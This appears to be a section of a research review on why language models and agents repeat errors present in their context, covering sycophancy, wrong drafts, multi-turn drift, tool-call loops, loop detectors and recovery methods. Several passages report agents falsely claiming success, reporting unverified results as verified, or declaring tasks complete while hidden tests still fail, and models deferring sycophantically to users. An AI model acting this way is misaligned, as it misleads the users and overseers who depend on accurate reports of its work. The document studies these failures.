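A model may also repeat a wrong answer because the user suggested it. This tendency, called sycophancy, can look like a context-locked error. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with errors placed either in the user's message or in what looked like the model's own earlier replies. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, accuracy dropped by 39% on average when the wrong answer came from the user and by 37% when it appeared to come from the model.

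On controversial yes-or-no questions, the models' own apparent replies influenced them more than the user's opinion did. The models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time without added context, 18% of the time when the user supported the opposite view, and 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as the model's earlier reply. Deference to the user therefore can't fully explain why the models changed position.

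### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning did not solve the problem when the error was a full worked solution, although Sinha and colleagues' result for Qwen3, where the error was a wrong total, might suggest that it does. *Contextual Drag* tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model solved problems either from the question alone or with one or two incorrect drafts in the prompt and an instruction to check each draft before writing a new solution.

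The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which these models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect answers, so the problems were hard but solvable. The table shows accuracy on the problems from two mathematics competitions, with 16 answers per problem:

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
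|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-20B lost far more. The individual figures are imprecise because only 10 problems from AIME 2024 and 21 from HMMT 2025 met the selection rule, but the drops also appeared on the larger sets. On 653 number puzzles, for example, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78% to 42%.

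Across four competitions, a single wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4. This is good evidence that strong models can resist a weaker model's mistakes. It is weaker evidence that they can resist their own, because the problems were hard for the weaker models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. A stricter test would give each model its own wrong drafts on problems that it often fails.

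Qwen3 models resisted earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment but not in Cheng and colleagues', probably because they had to use the earlier text differently in each. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, a model could ignore the old totals and start from the original data. Cheng and colleagues told the model to check a draft, so it had to work through the draft's faulty reasoning before writing its own.

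The drafts also influenced how the models approached the problem. Cheng and colleagues measured this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. Tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another.

Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 12, and the draft tries (12 − 2) × 3 − 5, which is 25. A model that stays close to the draft might try (12 − 3) × 2 + 5, which is 23 and has an expression tree of the same shape. The solution, 12 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2), has a tree of a different shape. In the experiment, answers written after a wrong draft had trees closer to the draft's than answers written from the question alone did.

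When Cheng and colleagues labeled the draft as wrong and warned the model not to copy its answer, accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except the one that mostly tests general knowledge. The model's Game of 24 answers also still resembled the draft.

They then looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models partly recovered on these attempts, and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B still solved only 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% without a draft. This comparison probably understates the harm from the draft, because a model is more likely to spot the error on problems that are easy for it.

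### More mistakes, fewer different answers

Nam and colleagues tested whether each additional failure makes things worse, which matters to a user who keeps arguing in the same chat. They repeated a wrong answer in the chat history up to ten times, using seven small open models and the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond.

The first three columns of numbers below show how many of a model's wrong answers repeated the error in the context. With three wrong options, about a third would match it by chance. The last two columns show the entropy of the model's answers over 50 attempts, which is 2 if they are spread evenly over the four options and 0 if they are all the same.

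| Model | Repeated error after 2 mistakes | After 5 | After 10 | Entropy with no mistakes | Entropy after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 83% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Nam and colleagues picked each wrong option at random, so the model had no particular tendency to choose it beforehand. The repetition must therefore come from the context. A model's initial performance on a question was also a poor predictor of its performance after seeing the mistakes.

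In the coding test, which used the three commercial models, five earlier wrong replies reduced accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%. These figures are harder to apply to ordinary use.

The 50 coding problems were ones each model had failed on its first try. This is a sensible choice because users mostly retry after a failure, but the drops in accuracy can't be generalized to all coding tasks. The injected error was the model's own most common mistake, when the researchers could find one by sampling, and such a mistake would often recur even in a new chat. A repeated mistake is therefore not always caused by the earlier error in the context, though the researchers account for this by comparing accuracy on the same problems with and without the injected error.

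The temperature was only 0.2, which can exaggerate a small effect. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and an error in the context raises the probability of the wrong one from 45% to 55% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the same error raises it from 27% to 73%. Verma's experiment used a temperature of 0.8, which is closer to how people normally use these models, and the losses were smaller.

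Finally, the simulated user never objected to a wrong answer and only asked the same question again. A model might reasonably take the lack of an objection as approval. Verma, who told the model that its program was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues, who labelled the draft as wrong, found that an objection doesn't remove the effect. But neither measured how much an objection would have helped in Nam and colleagues' setup.

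### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In real conversations, users often reveal what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues simulated this with 15 models and 600 tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split each task into pieces and had another model play the user and reveal one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many are needed and how fast they melt.

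When a task was split across several messages, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole task at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived as a list in one message, so splitting up the wording caused little of the drop. The models tended to offer a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that solution after the user supplied the missing facts.

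The losses came more from inconsistency than from lack of ability. The score in the best tenth of conversations fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst tenths more than doubled, to about 50 points. With the temperature set to 0, this gap nearly disappeared when GPT-4o received the whole task at once, but was still about 30 points in the conversations. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

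One of Laban and colleagues' additional tests comes close to the comparison that defines a context-locked error. At the end of the conversation, the user restated every piece of the task in a single message, so the model had the same information as in the list condition, plus the earlier conversation in its context. GPT-4o scored 76.6% this way and 90.9% with the list alone. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%, respectively. The earlier turns therefore lowered scores by 14 to 18 points, although they contained more than failed attempts.

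Later studies have reproduced the drop on newer models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task was given in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several.

Scores fell much less on coding. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42.1% and 43.0%, though they came from different developers and had all scored above 92% on the complete tasks. Such similar scores suggest that something in the test itself limits the score, so the average drop may make the models look worse than they are.

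When Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it, accuracy fell by another 8 points, although the task was unchanged. Across ten models, the rejected content appeared in 60% of the new errors. An explicit rejection, like Cheng and colleagues' label, didn't cancel the influence of text already in the context.

The drop isn't inevitable, and not all of it comes from earlier errors. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found that some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded into conversational clues. At least one model performed nearly as well as it did with a single message. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to a lack of ability.

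These conversations were all artificial, but the same kind of error occurs in real ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real chat logs. A user had received code that used a data-analysis method called UMAP and asked for another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from the old code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code.

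### Imitation, consistency and trust

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. A text with many errors is likely to contain more, so a model that predicts text well will assign a higher probability to further errors.

Bayes' rule applies here as it does to text loops. Suppose that 90% of the training texts come from careful writers who get 1% of steps wrong, and 10% from careless writers who get half of them wrong. The best prediction is then a 5.9% chance that the first step is wrong. If two of the first four steps are wrong, the writer is almost certainly careless, and the predicted chance that the next step is wrong rises to 49%.

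This argument explains why errors in general become more common, but copying better explains why the same error returns. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a command after seeing it fail, and traced the repetition to the wording of the failed command in the context. When the error message quoted the command, so that it appeared twice, the models were about twice as likely to repeat it. When the same command had failed twice, the effect of the failure record was about 28 times as large. An explicit instruction at the end of the transcript offset only about 3% of the total effect.

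Models also copy correct answers. Nam and colleagues gave models a valid but unusual solution to each of five programming problems. On three of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all 50 attempts after seeing the solution five times. Before seeing the solution, it had given between 3 and 27 different answers to each.

A model may also repeat an earlier answer because the answer is presented as its own. In most conversations that a model learns from, a speaker's later statements agree with the earlier ones. If this is a cause, the same error should have less effect when it comes from someone else. The evidence is mixed. Models changed position more often to match their own apparent replies than to match the user, but on the geometry problems the source made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues' drafts mostly came from other models and still did harm, so an error doesn't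 have to be the model's own to have an effect.

A model may also treat a draft as evidence of the right answer, since most worked solutions people write down are at least partly right. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance. But trust in the draft can't be the only cause, because labelling it as wrong did not restore accuracy.

Copying can't be the only cause either. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had stored a wrong value partway through a task, edited the record of what had happened, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the remaining values right when given a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length.

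In another version, they rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value originally. The share fell from 50% to 44%, although a model that simply copies what it sees should have benefited from the change. The models may have treated the step as finished and left the stored error alone. However, the note and the rewritten record also differed in position and apparent author, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

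An experiment to separate these explanations would have to keep the wrong draft in the same place and change one thing at a time. If models copy wording, paraphrasing the draft should weaken the effect. If they stay consistent with their own earlier answers, the effect should depend on whether the draft appears under the model's name, the user's or a stranger's. If they treat the draft as likely to be correct, the effect should depend on how reliable its author is said to be.

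### Training models to recover

Cheng and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh once it had found an error. They built 40,000 training examples in which the model correctly rejects a draft and then solves the problem without referring to it. Another 40,000 examples taught it to accept a correct draft and reuse the answer. The table shows accuracy on their hard competition problems:

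| Competition | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | No draft, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (10 problems) | 17.5% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2025 (13 problems) | 18.8% | 20.7% | 51.9% |
| HMMT 2024 (16 problems) | 13.3% | 19.2% | 40.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (21 problems) | 21.2% | 27.8% | 58.6% |

The large gain appears only on the ten problems from AIME 2024. On the other competitions, the trained model recovered a small part of what it had lost. It also became noticeably worse at using correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues had more success on some tasks by having the model clean up the drafts before using them, a form of context denoising.

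Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted wrong answers into the prompts during training and rewarded the model for still answering correctly. Gemma-2-2B, trained this way on a benchmark of school science questions, scored 88% on it with three mistakes in its context. It scored 71% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 55% before either kind of training.

On the much harder GPQA Diamond questions, the same model scored 34%, up from 4% after ordinary training. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 4% shows how strongly the model had been copying the wrong option. But it would score about 33% just by rejecting the option in the context and guessing among the other three. It may have learned to avoid whatever answer it sees, which would be harmful when that answer is right. A test with correct answers in the context would show whether it did.

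The gains also varied between models. Training Qwen3-4B with errors on the science questions didn't improve its average over three reasoning benchmarks, although a version trained on social reasoning did improve on that kind of question. Nam and colleagues add that the method doesn't reliably help a model correct itself over several real attempts. It restores the ability the model had before it saw the errors, which isn't enough for problems the model can't solve in a new chat.

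When a conversation reveals a task gradually, a model can be trained to respond as if it had received the complete task at once. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model the whole conversation and another copy the final task in a single message, then trained the first copy to match the second's token probabilities. Average accuracy in conversations rose from 40% to 51% across four models, with only small gains in coding. Accuracy fell in some conditions. For example, Qwen3-8B dropped from 38% to 23% on mathematics problems in which the user had proposed and rejected a change.

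*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that its self-training method recovered 75 to 100% of the accuracy lost in conversations, though the smallest model became worse at tasks given in one message. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also rewards a model for not answering when it lacks the necessary information. This addresses the problem earlier by keeping premature answers out of the context, where they could mislead the model later.

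### When a model can correct itself

Asking a model to check its own work is the most common response to a bad answer, but it often fails. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B improve its answers over several rounds, using each answer as the draft for the next. Accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers rose as more answers were added. Without a verifier, the model could not reliably keep its good answers and discard the bad ones.

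Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the running total before each addition. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks made them run out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

Self-correction can work when the user says what to look for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business data that showed a correlation but didn't establish a cause. The models pointed out this limitation in at least 92% of answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7 to 18% when asked for practical advice.

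Okumura then asked the models, in the same conversation, to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71 and 100% of the new answers were suitably cautious. The models evidently knew the relevant principle, and Okumura's request named it. A programmer who writes "that's wrong, try again" doesn't tell the model which principle to apply.

The earlier answer may still have done harm, because Okumura didn't try the same request in a new chat, where it might have worked even better. Adding a caveat to advice is also easier than finding the right solution to a problem after a wrong one.

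## Agents that repeat a failed action

In a chat, the user decides whether to try again. An agent makes that decision itself at every step, because it acts through tools and reads each result before acting again.

The software around the model, called the harness, runs this cycle. It gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model writes an action, such as a command or a mouse click. The harness carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the context. For a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard, the observation is a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task done or reaches a limit on steps.

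Suppose a computer-use agent clicks a button that doesn't respond, so the next screenshot looks the same as the last one. If the context contained only the task and the current screenshot, the model's input would be identical, and it would assign the same probability to each action as before. An agent that clicks the button with probability 90% would click it nine times on average before doing anything else, and under greedy decoding it would never stop.

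In practice the context also includes recent actions, so the main change in the model's input after a failed click is the record of that click. That record can make a repeat more or less likely. *Feedback That Backfires*, the study of small models that copy failed commands, found that the failed call was never the model's most likely next action before the failure, but afterwards it was on a large fraction of test items. The correct call usually differs from the failed one by a single argument, so it also became more likely, but by less.

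Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found the reverse for calls that had returned a result. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. At 300 points in its runs, they sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Failed calls may differ because they leave the agent still needing an answer, while a completed call gives it one it can use.

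Having many repeats of an action in the context can make a model more likely to repeat it again. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a frequency bias, in which models favour the action that appears most often in the context even when the context shows that another action has a higher reward. Reinforcement learning reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

### What counts as a loop

An agent loop occurs when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. Chen, Singh and colleagues compare each call with every earlier one in the run and define the loop rate as the share of tasks with at least one such repeat.

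In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and found one at row 3, column 0, but didn't mark it as visited. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same server both times.

Most scrolling doesn't count as a loop, because a loop requires the observation to stay the same. An agent reading a long page repeats the same scroll command, but each screenshot shows new text. At the bottom of the page the screen stops changing, and the next scroll counts as a loop. The first one is still useful because it shows that the page has ended, but a fifth is not.

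The definition is less reliable for polling, or repeatedly checking whether a job has finished. If an agent checks a running build ten times and gets "RUNNING" each time, the definition counts nine of the checks as loops, although waiting may be the right thing to do. The definition works best where only the agent's actions change the environment.

A user's bug report on Google's developer forum describes an agent that kept polling a command long after it had finished. The status tool kept returning "RUNNING" until the user cancelled the task. A detector that sees only the calls and observations can't distinguish this agent from one that is right to wait, so it would need other evidence, such as how long the job normally takes.

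Some endless loops come from the program around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches agent code for cycles with no effective limit on model or tool calls, and ran it on 6,549 repositories.

Looping runs fail more often than others. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, Chen, Singh and colleagues found average failure rates of 59.5% for runs with a loop and 33.4% for runs without one. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so the difference doesn't show how many failures the loops cause.

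Agents can also recover from a loop. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those. On the hard tasks, the best recovery rate was 12%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Part of that drop may be because the hard tasks are harder to complete even without a loop.

### Loops despite a record of past actions

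The history of a long task can exceed the context window, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. When Chen, Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-8B summarize its history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens, the loop rate on CodeGym rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it was 64.7%.

Summaries that list what the agent has already done did not stop agents from looping. The loop rate stayed between 52.0% and 62.7% across several versions, including a trace of every executed call and a ledger of attempted actions. In 25.2% of runs with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

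This is compatible with the finding that a record makes an immediate repeat unlikely. Even a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step gives about a one in three chance of at least one repeat over 12 steps, the average length of a run with the full history. The effect of the record also fades as the run continues. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples taken just after the first call, and in 16.5% once the later steps were also in the context.

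### Training on the agent's own recoveries

Keeping the record wasn't enough, so Chen, Singh and colleagues trained the model to use it. Their method, DeLoop, is a form of preference training in which the rejected example is a looping action and the preferred example is the first later action in the same run that broke the loop. In the server task, the model learns to prefer marking the server as visited over searching again.

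A program finds these pairs by comparing calls and observations, so nobody has to label them or know the right answer. Failed runs are useful as well, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from them. The researchers trained two larger models on pairs from their own runs and tested all three on CodeGym with summaries:

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Steps per task before | Steps per task after |
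|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |

The smallest model solved hardly any more tasks after its loops had nearly disappeared. Looping seems mostly to have wasted its steps without changing whether it solved a task. On 164 tasks that the trained version answered quickly, both versions solved 30.1%, but the trained one took 2.7 steps on average and the original took 13.0. The larger models gained about seven points, so loops probably made them fail some tasks.

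The training made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat a looping action, but no more likely to take the recorded recovery. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained version repeated the looping action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, and took the recovery 19.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% before. It ended the task immediately in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Training only on the recoveries, without the looping actions as a contrast, left the loop rate at 37.7%.

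The benefit was smaller on some other kinds of task. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a version trained on additional data from other environments still looped in 83.5% of tasks, down from 96.5% before training.

### Rules that detect loops

Developers who can't retrain the model can have the harness check for repetition. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, does this by default and can halt the agent. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the software checks for four identical action-observation pairs, three repeats of an action that ends in an error, or two pairs that keep alternating.

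Other rules compare only the actions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as repetitive if it makes the same call with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%.

The choice of rule determines which behaviour counts as a loop:

| Behaviour | Same call in three consecutive turns | Same call and observation at any earlier step | Same call and observation four times in a row |
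|---|---|---|---|
| Five scrolls down a page, with new text each time | Loop | No loop | No loop |
| Five checks on a running build, all returning "RUNNING" | Loop | Loop | Loop |
| One search repeated once, with other work in between | No loop | Loop | No loop |
| Five clicks on a dead button, each in a slightly different place | No loop | No loop | No loop |

A loop detector can also miss repeats or raise false alarms because of how it compares steps. OpenHands compares the text the model writes alongside each action, so an agent that rewords its reasoning can repeat a call without triggering the rule. An older version treated two command results as equal if the command and exit code matched, even if the output differed, so it could raise a false alarm about a build whose progress report was changing.

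OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, describes its rule for catching repeated calls in *Doom Loop Detection*. Five identical calls within one turn count as one, because the model hasn't yet seen a result. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), even reading the next part of the same file ends a streak of repeated calls.

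A looser rule would catch the clicks on the dead button, but it would also flag useful work. Chen, Singh and colleagues counted near-duplicate actions, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. These made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions when it had the full history, and they were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a two-step loop check for computer-use agents small enough to run on local hardware. First, a loose rule treats clicks close to each other as the same action and flags a third similar action within a short window. The model then judges from the current screenshot and recent steps whether the agent is stuck.

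The second check can fail too. In one example, an agent was installing Miniconda, a Python distribution, and kept pressing Enter to read through the licence. The model confirmed a loop even though its response mentioned that the licence text was scrolling, which meant the observation was changing. The harness then had the agent type "n" instead of pressing Enter, although declining a licence normally stops an installation.

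### Telling an agent that it is looping

The simplest response to a detected loop is to tell the agent about it. Lee and Choi tested this with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The model reviewed its recent steps, and if it found a loop, the harness added a note to the next prompt listing actions to avoid and suggesting a different approach.

After this feedback, the agent repeated the same action in 61.5% of cases and failed in 92.8%. In one failure, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the feedback only repeated the instruction to turn it on. Agents mostly loop on tasks they find hard, so a high failure rate is expected even if the feedback helps a little. Over the whole benchmark, the feedback raised the share of tasks solved from 35.3% to 37.0%.

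Chen, Singh and colleagues also found little benefit from reminders. Qwen3-8B looped in 58.7% of tasks when the harness reminded it that it was stuck, and in 55.3% when it had to criticize its own behaviour first, compared with 57.3% without either. When they added a blocker that rejected repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

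Stronger models respond better. Lee and Choi adapted their feedback from the system in *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026). In that system, if two identical actions produce no visible change, the agent must switch to another way of interacting, such as from clicking to the command line. If the same screen appears three times, it must change its whole strategy.

This feedback reduced the share of steps Gemini 3 Flash spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%, and raised the share of OSWorld tasks it solved with a 50-step limit from 58.9% to 63.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looped about half as often, gained 1.4 percentage points with a 50-step limit and almost nothing with a 100-step limit. The choice of models may not fully explain why these results differ from Lee and Choi's, because Han and colleagues' system also includes a separate coding agent, which gives the main agent a practical alternative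 to clicking.

Feedback can also change an agent's action without correcting the belief behind it. In 68 of the runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's record contained evidence against its mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 19 others, they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents usually responded to trouble with a new plan or a retry that kept the mistaken belief, so they repeated the mistake in another form.

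### Comparing several candidate actions

Lee and Choi had the model propose several actions and blocked those that would continue the loop, instead of relying on the model to follow advice. Once the model has confirmed a loop, CANDID draws four candidate actions from the same state. The harness discards malformed actions, claims that the task is finished, and actions that match the loop. It also merges duplicates. If several candidates remain, the model picks one. If none remain, the agent carries out the action it originally proposed.

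The four candidate actions were all distinct in 47.7% of 2,496 interventions and all identical in 8.4%, so an agent that keeps repeating one action can often produce others from the same state. But in 83.9% of interventions, all four were the same type of action, such as a click, and differed at most in details such as the position, so many of them would fail in the same way.

A better measure is how often at least one candidate survived the filter. This happened in 57% of interventions, and in the other 43% the agent kept its original action. If each of the four samples had the same chance of surviving, a single new sample would escape the loop only about 19% of the time, since 1 − 0.81⁴ is about 57%. The actual rate for a single sample is probably higher, because some screens offer many alternatives and others almost none, but it can't exceed 57%.

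The prompt for the candidates also included written feedback about what to avoid, and Lee and Choi sampled them at temperature 1.0 instead of the agent's usual 0.7. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. They did find that accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidates from one to four, with little further gain from eight.

CANDID also includes a check on finishing too early. When the agent declares a task done, the harness draws four more samples and accepts the claim only if all the valid ones agree. Lee and Choi chose the controls for each model according to its typical failures, and averaged the results over five runs:

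| Model | Controls | Tasks solved, limit of 50 steps | Tasks solved, limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Both | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Check on finishing | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

The gains range from 2.0 to 4.5 points, but the model with the largest gain didn't use loop recovery. Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model that used loop recovery alone, gained 2 points. In the closest comparison for the 30B model, written feedback about both loops and finishing solved 35.8% of tasks, and CANDID solved 38.8%.

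Agents that escape a loop often still fail the task. Of 192 tasks in which loop recovery intervened, 158 (82%) still failed. Lee and Choi found that loop recovery alone greatly reduced loops on the 30B model, but in some of those runs the agent then falsely claimed success.

Intervening after two similar actions instead of three removed nearly all of the 8B model's gain, probably because it interrupted useful repetition. Sampling several candidates at every step lowered the 30B model's success rate from 35.3% with no intervention to 23.5%.

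## Pruning the context, restarting and rolling back

A failed attempt may contain information that the next one needs, but keeping the attempt in the context makes the same failure more likely. Remedies differ in how much of the attempt they remove from the context. For an agent, they also differ in how they handle the environment, because a failed attempt changes files as well as the context.

| Remedy | What the context keeps | The agent's files |
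|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or filtering the failed attempt | A cleaned-up version of it | Unchanged |
| Dropping old observations or the conversation | The task, with a summary or the latest steps | Unchanged |
| Rollback | Everything up to a checkpoint, usually with notes | Restored to the checkpoint |
| Restart with notes | The task and the notes | Reset |
| Restart with nothing | The task | Reset |

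### Cleaning up a failed draft

Cheng and colleagues, who measured how wrong drafts lower reasoning models' accuracy, also tested two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to improve it. In the second, the model writes a high-level strategy without seeing the draft, then uses the strategy to pick out the steps that look correct and useful. Averaging their results over six open models gives:

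| Context | Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | Science questions (GPQA) | Code reasoning (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 59.2% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Wrong draft, left as it was | 48.6% | 28.9% | 52.1% |
| Wrong draft, rewritten | 59.3% | 36.0% | 62.2% |
| Wrong draft, filtered | 57.5% | 54.4% | 60.9% |

Filtering restored almost all the lost accuracy on the science questions but only about half on code. Rewriting restored less than a third on the science questions, probably because the model has to read the wrong draft to revise it. Results varied between models. On the 21 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored lower with a filtered draft than with no draft (45.8% versus 58.6%), while Nemotron-32B scored higher (92.0% versus 80.4%).

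Both methods at least double the computation, and on average neither did noticeably better than having no draft. If the context contains only the question and a failed solution, deleting the solution is simpler and works at least as well. Cleaning makes more sense when the conversation also contains facts that the original prompt lacked, but this experiment didn't test that case.

### Clearing the conversation but not the files

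An agent's harness can delete old tool results, or the whole conversation, without changing the files. This can backfire if the agent loses track of what it has done. In the experiments by Chen, Singh and colleagues, Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when summaries replaced its older steps.

In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested clearing the entire context of coding agents that were fixing bugs in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. They discarded the conversation, kept the edited files and gave each agent an automatic summary of the files' state. The agents then failed in different ways, but they didn't fix more bugs.

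One possible reason is that the failed attempt also remains in the files. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave five other models the original request and the leftover files, without the earlier conversation. These models succeeded less often than they did from a clean start, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on software repositories and 20.6 to 34.9 points on command-line tasks.

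The leftover work usually looked finished. In the repositories, the median case already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The new agents tended to accept the work instead of checking it against the request, and in 59 to 88% of their failed runs on repositories, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. One agent inspected the changes, ran the available tests and submitted without editing any files, which left 11 hidden tests failing. The same agent had passed those tests when it worked from a clean start.

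Li and colleagues didn't tell the new agents that the earlier attempt had failed, so a user who reports the failure should get better results. Still, a programmer who opens a new chat and pastes in the broken function brings part of the failed attempt along. Restoring the old conversation may not help, since the same paper cites an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which more context from the failed attempt could hurt performance.

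### Rolling back both the context and the files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's context and files together. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves the model's context and a snapshot of its working folder as a checkpoint. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it can list up to 80 earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what failed and what to try instead. The software then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note, and the agent continues.

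The system was tested on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 ordered requirements. After each submission, the agent is told only the first requirement it hasn't met. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail at the same requirement.

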